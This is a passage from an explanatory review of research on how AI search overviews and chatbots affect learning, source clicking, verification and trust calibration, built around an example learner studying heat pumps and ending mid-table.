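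### Does time on task explain the pattern?

When people learn less with AI, it may be mainly because they stop sooner. Contractor and Reyes separate two ways AI could affect learning, by changing how long people study or how much they learn per minute. They gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. They therefore mostly measured learning per minute, and they found a gain.

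Several other results fit this explanation. Melumad and Yun's participants spent less time learning when they had summaries, and their advice was thinner. According to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*, Barcaui's ChatGPT users spent an average of 3.2 hours on their assignment, compared with 5.8 for the other group. When Divekar and colleagues gave students the same short time limit, neither the time spent nor the total scores differed significantly between the tools.

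The largest body of data comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, they finished their homework 30% faster and got better marks for it, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished homework very quickly and got high marks for it, which suggests that they had AI do the work. AI users who spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little. But students chose whether to use AI and how long to work, so those who worked longer may simply have been more motivated.

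Spending less time does not explain other results. Stadler and colleagues gave both groups 20 minutes to research sunscreen, and the ChatGPT users still included fewer relevant points in their advice. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers using AI scored lower although they were not significantly faster. The chatbot users in *Search or Chat* spent about eight minutes on their topic, compared with five and a half for search users, but did no better. They may have spent some of that time waiting for long answers or reading them.

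Time on task probably explains only part of the pattern. This inference comes from comparing studies that also differed in topics, tools, participants and tests. An experiment could check it directly by randomly assigning people a tool and a study time, such as 5 or 30 minutes, and testing them without the tool a few weeks later. If the loss came only from stopping early, people who studied for the same time should do equally well with either tool.

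Even if that turned out to be true, the loss could still harm people learning on their own. Ruth doesn't have a set 35-minute session. If she reads an overview for one minute instead of searching for twenty, she may learn more per minute but still end the day knowing less about heat pumps.

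## Do readers check the sources behind an overview?

Ruth could open the pages her overview cites to make up for some of that lost reading and to check what it told her about heat pumps. Google expects people to do this. Its head of search, Liz Reid, writes in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that visible sources help users learn where information comes from and how to explore further. She thinks an AI response can give people "the lay of the land" before they click to learn more.

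Others think people don't feel the need to click when a summary at the top of the page answers their question. Saharsh Agarwal, who studies online platforms at the Indian School of Business, makes this argument in an interview with Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. That would explain why only about a quarter of Melumad and Yun's participants opened any links in their summaries.

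### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this on people's own searches. Through Prolific, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the extension. For 396 people, it left Google unchanged. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. For the remaining 295, it redirected every search to Google's AI Mode. In the two main groups, more than 95% of people said afterwards that they hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure.

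For people who couldn't see overviews, the extension also recorded when Google would have shown one, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without an overview. This matters because people who type a long question may click less than people who type a shop's name, whether or not they see an overview.

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), in its revised version of June 2026, found that overviews cut outbound organic clicks by 39.8%. These are clicks from the results page to outside websites, excluding advertisements. Searches that ended without such a click rose by 34.5%.

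PPC Land gives the figures behind these percentages. People made 0.37 clicks per search when they saw an overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The share of searches without a click was 73% with the overview and 54% without it. Overviews made a large difference, but people opened nothing in more than half of these searches even when the overview was hidden.

When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension didn't change their behaviour except by hiding overviews. Agarwal and Sen also told Seufert that they swapped the two groups after the main experiment, and people again clicked more when they couldn't see overviews.

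The April draft reported slightly smaller effects, a 38% fall in clicks and a 33% rise in searches without a click. It covered 70,132 searches, compared with 68,089 in June. The June version also added results by query type. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search for informational queries, which made up 71% of searches. The researchers found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or trying to buy something, but they had far fewer of those searches to study. The evidence is therefore strongest for informational searches like Ruth's.

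### Time on the pages visited, and satisfaction

The lost visits might not matter much for learning if people would have left those pages almost immediately. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid says AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves.

Agarwal and Sen's June version adds results, missing from the April draft, on how long people spent on the pages they opened, how often they went back to the search results, and how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. Hiding overviews led to about two thirds more clicks, so if most of the extra visits had been very short, the averages should have shifted noticeably. Overviews therefore seem to replace ordinary visits as well as quick ones.

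*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) had time on the clicked page as a preregistered main outcome, so the researchers didn't choose it after seeing the data. But time on a page is hard to measure accurately, and someone can leave a page open without reading it. Sen also told Seufert that Google may be measuring something the experiment couldn't observe, such as later purchases.

In a survey after the two weeks, the groups with and without overviews both gave Google an average of about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal points out that people may have forgotten small conveniences by then.

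For website owners, this suggests that overviews take away visitors without doing much for users. For learners, the lesson is that people who saw overviews visited fewer pages but rated the information they found just as highly, so they had no sense that they were missing anything. Agarwal and Sen didn't test what anyone had learned, so we can't tell from the equal ratings whether both groups knew equally much.

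People clicked even less in AI Mode, 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the group with ordinary Google. People in AI Mode also rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But many of them uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed may have been unusual. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

### How often people open a cited source

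In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, reports the same figure. Both publications describe 900 adults and 68,879 searches in the same month, and Chapekis and colleagues work at Pew. They report one study, so the matching figures are not independent confirmation.

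In Pew's study, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and wording of queries and for each person's habits. This kind of study can't establish that overviews caused the differences, and Google disputed Pew's methods. However, Agarwal and Sen used random assignment, which can test cause, and also found a large drop in clicks.

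The 1% figure is approximate, because the researchers never saw the results pages that people saw. They repeated the searches in April 2025 and checked whether the next page each person had visited was among the overview's links. They would have missed a click if Google had since changed its sources, or if the person had opened a source beyond the first three. They may also have overcounted, because when a link appeared both in the overview and in the ordinary results, they counted it as a click on the overview.

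Links inside overviews drew about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, according to their ProMarket article. This agrees fairly well with Pew's results, although Pew reports shares of visits rather than clicks. Pew found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an overview and an ordinary result in 8%, so about 11% of those clicks went to cited sources.

Some overviews give readers no sources to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that 327 cited none. Overviews were more likely to lack sources when the question was longer, more complex or riskier, which is when a reader would have the most reason to check.

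Google has since made its links more prominent. In May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced more links right beside the text they relate to. On a desktop, hovering over one of these links now shows a preview with the site's name or the page's title. Pew collected its data before these changes, as did Agarwal and Sen, so people may click more now, but Budaraju gives no figures on clicks.

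The previews could also help people check a source without clicking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in their mid-2025 versions. The students hovered over sources more often than they clicked them, but both were uncommon, even though judging accuracy was the whole task. Rates were highest for ChatGPT's sources, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. These numbers are very rough because there were only 12 students, but they show how counting clicks can miss some of the checking people do.

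### Where students looked when they had to verify

Eye tracking records where people look, so it can reveal more than clicks do. In the experiment with Chinese vocational students in May and June 2026, Ma and colleagues gave 32 students ChatGPT running GPT-5.3, another 32 the Bing search engine without AI answers, and a third group of 32 both. The students had up to 20 minutes for the problem about online returns and up to 10 for a similar problem, which tested near transfer, the ability to apply what they had learned to a problem of much the same kind.

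The researchers measured how long students looked at information about sources, such as links, publishers' names and dates. The times in minutes below are estimates from the group averages.

| | ChatGPT only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Approximate time spent on it | 2 min 10 s | 4 min 15 s | 5 min 10 s |
| Students who tried to check a claim against another source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
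| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Average time for both problems | 24.2 min | 29.1 min | 26.8 min |
| Average near-transfer score | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Students with both tools scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher on the second problem than those with only ChatGPT, and about 0.7 higher than those with only Bing. The difference between the ChatGPT and Bing groups wasn't statistically significant.

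These results don't show who would check sources without being asked, because the researchers told all the students to verify their claims. They also barred the ChatGPT group from opening outside pages, so if ChatGPT showed no sources, those students had none to look at. Asking ChatGPT for a second source counted as an attempt to check, whereas students with Bing had to open and compare at least two independent sources. Much of the gap between 25% and 78% therefore reflects what the students were able to do.

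The scores have a similar problem because graders marked the quality of students' sources as well as the accuracy and completeness of their answers. This put the ChatGPT group at a disadvantage. Students who checked sources could also score higher partly because the graders rewarded them for it.

The group with only Bing and the group with both tools are easier to compare because everyone in them could open web pages. They checked sources at fairly similar rates, but the students who also had ChatGPT did better and finished sooner. ChatGPT seems to have helped when students could check its answers on the web, at least while they still had both tools.

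Across the three groups, students who compared sources tended to score higher. The number of sources they clicked made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for comparing. The same was true among the 64 students who could use the web. More careful students may have been more likely both to compare sources and to score well, but it makes sense that comparing two pages would help more than opening them.

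### Clicking, verifying and learning

A study that measures only whether readers click, verify or learn can seem to measure all three. Suppose Ruth reads in an overview that a heat pump works at −15°C. She might click the source to see a picture of the machine, which wouldn't verify the claim. She could also verify it without clicking, by running a new search and reading the result snippets below the overview, or by asking a neighbour who owns a heat pump. Pew would have recorded the new search only as continuing to use Google.

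Most of the visits that disappeared in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were probably made to find an answer rather than to verify an AI one, because people whose overviews were hidden had no summary to check. The 39.8% fall therefore shows how often a summary replaces reading a website, not how much less people verify. Clicks on cited sources are a better guide to verification, though some people click out of curiosity. The diaries in Mittal and colleagues' nutrition study are another clue, since only 3% of the ChatGPT entries mentioned using another source, compared with 19% of the Google entries.

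Opening a page doesn't always lead readers to the right answer either. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, many people who opened a search result still got the medical question wrong.

Verifying something is also different from learning it. Ruth could confirm on a manufacturer's website that a compressor makes the refrigerant hotter without understanding why the refrigerant must first be colder than the air. She could also learn a good deal from an accurate overview without checking it. The click studies are good evidence that people read fewer websites when they see an overview, but they didn't measure understanding or memory. The experiments that tested knowledge had conflicting results on whether people also learn less.

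### When it makes sense to skip a source

Nobody has time to check everything. Reid gives the example of someone who asks when the next full moon is and is satisfied with the first answer. A mistake is unlikely and would do little harm, so opening three websites about the moon would be a waste of time. In general, checking is worth the effort when:

chance the answer is wrong × chance that checking would reveal the mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

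Suppose an overview tells Ruth that an 8-kilowatt heat pump will be enough for her house. In this invented example, there is a 10% chance that the overview is wrong, a 50% chance that the cited page would reveal the mistake, and replacing a pump that is too small would cost £3,000. Checking the page would save her £150 on average (0.1 × 0.5 × £3,000), which is well worth ten minutes' reading.

Ruth needs to know something about heating to estimate these numbers. A heating engineer would ask at what outdoor temperature the machine delivers 8 kilowatts, because it may deliver much less on a freezing night. To Ruth, "8 kilowatts" looks like as plain a fact as the date of the full moon. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that about one claim in nine in AI Overviews lacks support in its sources, but she can't tell from that average whether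 this claim is one of them. Even if she opens the source, she may not notice that the figure applies only to mild weather.

A reader can better judge how much a mistake would matter when she knows what she will use the answer for. Before signing a contract with a heat pump installer, she can check the claims her decision depends on, even those that sound obvious. This is harder when she is only trying to understand the subject. If she wrongly believes that a heat pump makes heat from electricity, the mistake does no harm that day, but much of what she reads next will make less sense.

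## Do readers trust AI answers as much as they deserve?

Ruth can't check most of what she reads in an overview, so her beliefs depend on which claims she accepts unchecked. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an answer and how likely it is to be right. A reader can accept AI answers about as often as the answers are right and still catch almost no mistakes, so comparing those two rates isn't enough to measure calibration.

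Suppose Ruth reads 100 claims about heat pumps, of which 90 are right. She accepts 95% of the right ones (85.5 claims, on average) and 80% of the wrong ones (8 claims). In total she accepts 93.5 claims from a source that is right about 90, which looks like sensible trust. But the share of her new beliefs that is false is:

8 / (85.5 + 8) ≈ 8.6%

If she had believed everything, 10% of the claims she accepted would have been wrong, so her judgement has hardly helped. If she still accepted 95% of the right claims but only 40% of the wrong ones, that share would fall to 4 / (85.5 + 4), or about 4.5%.

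General suspicion would not have the same effect. If Ruth accepted 60% of the claims at random, she would believe 54 true ones and 6 false ones, so 10% of the claims she believed would still be false, and she would have rejected 36 true ones. To distinguish good judgement from general suspicion, researchers need to measure how often people accept right answers and, separately, how often they accept wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance.

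### How often AI answers are wrong

The most useful recent figures on the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews come from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested them for the New York Times. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times's 2026 article as reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes tests of 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual accuracy. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. If Ruth became no more careful and still accepted 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, as in the first example, that improvement would cut her share of false beliefs from 12.9% to 7.7%.

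Over the same months, the links became less useful for checking. The share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy rates, this means that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. If Ruth had believed only what the links fully supported, she would have rejected about 51 of every 100 answers in February even though they were correct.

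The article's examples show several ways an overview can go wrong. One overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Of its three links, one gave no date, one was vague, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. Another overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to a list of members that included him. Opening the link would have exposed that mistake, but it would not have helped with a third overview, which named a BBC podcast host as a leading hot-dog-eating journalist. He had invented a hot-dog-eating contest in a blog post to see whether Google would repeat it, so the source supported the false claim.

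Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second point matters for someone like Ruth, because an explanation of the refrigerant cycle can be wrong in ways that a date can't. Oumi also marked the answers with its own AI system, which can make mistakes. The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is much less reliable than the percentages, because it applies the error rate to all Google searches, including the many that produce no overview.

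The largest audit by human judges found more problems, but it covered news and defined a problem more broadly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. ASIS International reports that 81% had at least one problem when minor ones are included.

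Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of sourcing problems. In the full EBU and BBC report, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. If the four assistants answered about the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 17%. The average across assistants is therefore a poor guide to the sourcing of any one of them.

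The broadcasters' findings don't give an error rate for overviews about heat pumps. News changes daily, so an answer about it can go out of date, while an explanation of a compressor stays true. The journalists were also judging how AI companies used work like their own, which may have made them strict about attribution. A BBC study published in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, and that share had fallen to 37% in the broadcasters' study.

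### Summaries in a search engine for social scientists

Summaries should work well in academic search, because the model has only a few documents to describe and readers know they should consult those documents. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, tested this in a social science search engine. They told two models to summarise the top five results for each of ten queries, using only the results' titles, abstracts and keywords, and to cite every result. Three of the researchers then compared the summaries with that material.

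Of GPT-4o mini's summaries, five were fully correct, four were partly correct and one was incorrect. Llama 4 Scout, a model that anyone can download, produced two correct summaries and eight partly correct ones. The researchers sorted the mistakes into six types.

| Type of mistake | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Describing content inaccurately or without support | 3 | 3 |
| Guessing how a result relates to the query | 3 | 0 |
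| Leaving out a result | 2 | 0 |
| Giving a wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 |
| Grouping unrelated studies together | 0 | 2 |
| Formatting or language mistakes | 0 | 2 |

Some of these mistakes would be hard for a reader to notice. One summary mentioned "marriage transfers" when the source mentioned only marriage. A missing result is even harder to notice, because nothing in the paragraph looks wrong. Ten queries are too few to give a good estimate of how common each mistake is, but they show that giving a model the right documents doesn't guarantee a faithful summary.

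The within-subjects study mentioned earlier used this search engine. In September 2025, 30 social scientists and social science students did one task of up to ten minutes with summaries from GPT-4o mini and another without them. The summaries made no significant difference to the four main outcomes of workload, perceived usefulness, satisfaction and confidence in choosing what to read. In an exploratory comparison, participants rated the task about 10 points less mentally demanding on a 100-point scale when they had summaries. Half preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and the rest had no preference.

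The participants rated the summaries' reliability at 4.77 out of 7, lower than their usefulness (5.20) or clarity (5.43). The lower rating seems reasonable given how many mistakes the researchers had found, but it can't show that participants trusted the summaries the right amount, because Schott and colleagues did not record which mistakes each person saw or whether anyone believed them.

### An AI search tool with a mistake in it

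To measure how often readers accept wrong answers, researchers need experiments in which they know which answers were wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. In spring 2023, they randomly assigned 51 people to a search tool running GPT-3.5, which gave written answers without sources, and the rest to link-based search.

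In the first four tasks, the AI tool was mostly reliable, and its users chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for users of link-based search. Across the experiment, AI users averaged 1.6 minutes per task and link users 3.4. For the fifth task, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 often got wrong because it gave the figure with the seats up. In that task, 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of link users.

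Behind that 47%, everyone followed the answer they got. The researchers' breakdown adds up to 24 people who received right information, all of whom chose the right car, and 27 who received wrong information, all of whom chose the wrong one. With so few people, the true acceptance rate for wrong answers could be nearer 90% than 100%, but there is no sign that anyone could tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of those who got a wrong answer in a single query had pasted in the whole question. The 11 people who sent at least four queries all got accurate figures.

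The AI users and link users rated their tools equally reliable, but the AI users enjoyed the experience more. The AI tool used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and couldn't look anything up, so its error rate can't be used to judge the accuracy of current overviews. The readers' behaviour is more likely to apply to current tools, especially since people are less likely to expect a mistake from a tool that is usually reliable.

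Spatharioti and colleagues also found that colouring numbers by their probability made people more selective about trusting them. In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool running GPT-3. Some saw measurements in red when the model had given its chosen number a probability of 50% or less, and others also saw likelier numbers in green. On the task with a mistake in the AI's answer, 26% chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours.

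The colours worked by prompting people to check more often when the answer was wrong. Among people who saw colours and began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did when it was wrong. However, the researchers had set up the tool so that its mistakes would usually come with low probabilities. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong number a high probability, and the tool would then colour it green.

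### Explanations and sources

An overview gives an explanation and links to sources as well as an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half the replies were wrong. Replies came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

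Each question had two possible answers, and the table counts people as accepting Theta's answer if they submitted the same one. The last column is a calculation that applies the acceptance rates to a tool that is right 90% of the time, for comparison with Ruth's example.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that would be false |
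|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 11.4% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 10.5% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 9.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 9.7% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People who had both explanations and sources, as readers of an overview usually do, still accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers.

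The last column stays close to 10%, the figure for someone who believes everything. But Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot study, so many wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. This is probably why people with a bare answer accepted wrong ones more often. The differences between the rows are better evidence than the rates, which would probably look better for ordinary questions.

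Some people wrote that having sources made an answer more credible. Opening a source seems to have helped somewhat, but people who did so still accepted Theta's wrong answers 63% of the time, compared with 76% when they had sources but opened none. People chose whether to click, so the difference may not be due to clicking. Theta's sources were also real and mostly accurate. If more than half of an overview's correct answers have links that don't fully support them, as Oumi found in February, links may reassure people without helping them check the answer.

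In three replies, Theta's explanation contradicted its answer. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People still accepted 69.7% of these wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident and in so few replies that something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

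### A chatbot and a search engine together

People outside experiments can check an AI answer with a search engine, so tests that allow only one tool may exaggerate overreliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot running GPT-4.1 and a button that opened Google results, and let them use anything else they liked. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The chatbot's first answer was right for three questions and wrong for the other three.

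Yazan and colleagues don't list acceptance rates, but we can estimate them from their statistical models. A typical person using the neutral-toned chatbot would accept roughly 70% to 75% of right answers and 35% to 45% of wrong ones. The margins of error are wide, but Yazan's participants seem to have told right answers from wrong ones much better than Kim's did. Being free to search may have helped, although the two experiments also used different questions.

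By the same estimate, people who saw a warmer chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, would accept a little over half of the wrong answers. Warmth also seemed to make people more willing to accept right answers, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided what to believe.

Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person, and the accuracy of the chatbot's answer made no detectable difference. Even careful people were poorly calibrated, since they spent as much effort checking right answers as wrong ones. Low click rates on overviews don't reveal this problem, because they don't show whether the answers people left unchecked were right or wrong.

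Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with better answers, but people who consulted other AI tools more tended to do better. This doesn't mean Ruth should check one chatbot with another, because the researchers picked questions on which web pages conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the wrong one. For example, one question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 (France) as correct and 2000 as wrong, but Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, so a person could search carefully and still choose that year.

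### Trust as a general attitude

In Yazan's experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to accept their answers, right or wrong. Each standard deviation of additional trust was associated with about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer and 1.7 times the odds of accepting a right one. The researchers measured trust after the questions, though, so catching the chatbot in a mistake may have lowered some people's trust, rather than low trust helping them catch it.

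A survey of students raises a similar problem of cause and effect. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students who trusted generative AI more also used it more in their coursework. Students whose use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand why things work.

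Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that trust leads to routine use, which then weakens students' habits of thought. But students who already disliked puzzling over problems may have turned to AI for that reason, and come to trust it because it served them well. A heavy workload could also make students reflect less and use AI more. The researchers questioned each student only once, so they can't tell these explanations apart, and they say their results show associations, not causes.

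All the scores were self-reported, and students with strong views about AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey also can't show that anyone trusted AI too much, because it didn't test whether students accepted wrong answers or measure how often the AI they used was right. A student who trusts a reliable tool and reflects less may learn less without trusting the tool too much.

### What a newcomer can't notice

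Ruth knew too little about the 8-kilowatt heat pump to know what to ask, and she could miss a plain mistake for the same reason. An overview might wrongly tell her, for example, that the refrigerant is warmer than the winter air when it absorbs heat outside. The sentence would be clear, use the right words and appear among true ones.

Readers who don't know a subject have to judge an explanation partly by how it sounds. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which superficial features swayed people's judgement of explanations more when they had little time or prior knowledge. One such feature is fluency, or how smoothly a text reads. Fluency can be a rough guide to how well a human writer knows the subject, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. The people who trust an overview most may therefore be those least able to judge it. Two participants in the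 academic-search study thought summaries would be more useful for topics they didn't know, where they would also have been less likely to notice a mistake.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt more familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On average, people rated their familiarity at only about 2 out of 7, so even those who felt more familiar may have known just enough for the wrong answer to sound familiar. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The chatbot wrongly answered the malaria mosquito, and many people have heard that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal. The right answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India.

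None of these experiments both varied how familiar people were with the topic and measured how often they accepted wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues only asked people how familiar they felt, and Kim and colleagues gave everyone difficult questions. Schott and colleagues came closest, by having each person search once on a topic they knew and once on an assigned topic. On familiar topics, people opened an average of 3.9 results with summaries and 5.8 without, while on assigned topics they opened 3.8 with summaries and 3.4 without, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Some participants may also have known a lot about the assigned topics, such as attitudes to democracy in Europe.

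Researchers could test this directly by teaching a randomly chosen half of the participants the basics of heat pumps, then showing everyone the same mixture of right and wrong overviews. If the lesson made people reject more of the wrong overviews without rejecting more of the right ones, it would have improved their calibration. If it only made them more confident, they might accept more right and wrong overviews alike, as the people who felt familiar with Yazan's topics did.

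## Do suggested questions widen or narrow what people explore?

A newcomer who can't spot a mistake in an overview probably can't see what it leaves out either. Heat pumps usually heat a house with cooler water than a gas boiler does, so Ruth may need bigger radiators. She won't think to ask about that, because she never had to with her old boiler. If "Will I need new radiators?" appeared under her overview, she could click on it and find out about the expense in advance.

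The main argument for suggested questions is that people often struggle to say what they want to know when they lack background knowledge. *Investigating Conversational Search Behavior For Domain Exploration* (2023), a laboratory study of 26 people exploring an unfamiliar subject by text chat, starts from this premise. In *Tutor Chat Suggestions*, a help page for an AI tutor for schools, Morgan gives much the same reason for the three follow-ups that the tutor offers after each answer.

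The argument against suggested questions is that people may learn more by forming a question than by choosing one. To ask how freezing air can contain any heat, Ruth had to notice that something didn't make sense and put it into words.

The system's designers and its model also limit what suggestions cover. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) describes a workplace assistant that suggests questions following up or expanding on its last answer. When its developers analysed what users asked next, 30% of the questions were expansions and 11% were follow-ups, but over 35% were unrelated to anything earlier in the session. Many of those users had probably moved on to another task. Still, if Ruth's overview leaves out radiators, suggestions based on it may leave them out too. Her first query therefore matters a good deal, and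 a third of the ChatGPT diary entries in Mittal and colleagues' nutrition study described starting with a narrow query.

### The missing experiment

Researchers don't seem to have given suggested questions to only some learners and then tested what both groups learned, or at least no such experiment is easy to find. One wouldn't be hard to run, since Morgan's tutor already has a switch that turns the suggestions on and off.

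The closest study is Klar (2026), *When ChatGPT Asks Back*, in which 71 high school students did 15 minutes of research with a chatbot based on ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the chatbot ended every answer with a question that checked their understanding or asked them to reflect, and these students gave more reflective replies. But they had to answer the questions themselves, whereas a chatbot answers a suggested question as soon as the user clicks it.

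Ruth could make a suggested question more demanding by guessing the answer before she clicked. People tend to learn more from a text if they first try to answer questions about it, even when they guess wrong. But she has little reason to guess on a results page, where the answer is only a click away.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It concerns the quality of learners' own questions and the range of things people look at, and most of it comes from tools other than a list of suggestions under an overview.

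### How good are learners' own questions?

Suggested questions help more if beginners ask poor questions without them. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems each to investigate with ChatGPT 3.5. Each problem came with a suggested question on paper, which the researchers had made either precise or vague. Pupils judged the suggestion, then either typed it in or wrote their own question. The researchers classed ChatGPT's answers as high-level if they were clear and required some thought, for example by explaining a mechanism.

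The precise suggestions led to high-level answers 84.4% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the pupils' own questions and 31.1% for the vague suggestions, which the researchers had designed to be bad.

The researchers had checked in advance that the precise suggestions worked, so the 84.4% reflects carefully chosen questions. Questions that a search engine generates automatically may do worse. Pupils also decided when to write their own questions, and they may have done so mainly on problems that confused them. A current model would probably answer a vague question better than ChatGPT 3.5 did. Because every problem came with a suggestion, the study can't show how the pupils would have done without any.

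The pupils were also poor judges of both the suggestions and ChatGPT's answers. Abdelghani and colleagues used a sensitivity index, on which 0 means someone accepts good and bad items equally often. The average was 0.19 for suggestions and 0.07 for answers, and neither differed reliably from 0. Pupils rated 71.4% of the poor answers as at least partly useful, almost the same as the 75.9% for high-level answers. Even when they thought a suggestion was bad, they used it about three quarters of the time.

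The 63 pupils also rarely asked follow-up questions. They asked 22 in total over 378 attempts at a problem, and 49 pupils asked none. They explained about half of the problems correctly in their own words.

These results support both arguments. Learners like these could gain a lot from good suggestions, because their own questions were weak and they rarely asked a second one. But they would follow bad suggestions almost as readily, so the benefit depends heavily on who or what writes the questions.

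### Hints and clickable links

A chatbot can also hint that there is more to ask without supplying the question. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (Yamamoto, 2024) bases this idea on the cliffhangers that end television episodes. In August 2023, 282 Japanese adults used a chatbot running GPT-3.5 to form opinions on three debate topics each, such as whether restaurants should offer doggy bags. Everyone first received the same kind of overview, but Yamamoto varied what came after it.

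The hint said that one kind of person would support the proposal "for one reason or another" and that another kind would oppose it, without giving reasons. Some participants saw only the hint, while others could also click links to read what these people might think. For comparison, one group got one-line summaries of the two opinions and another got nothing extra.

| Added to the first answer | Questions per topic | Time per topic | Share of possible perspectives in the written opinion |
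|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.56 | 9 min 27 s | 42.1% |
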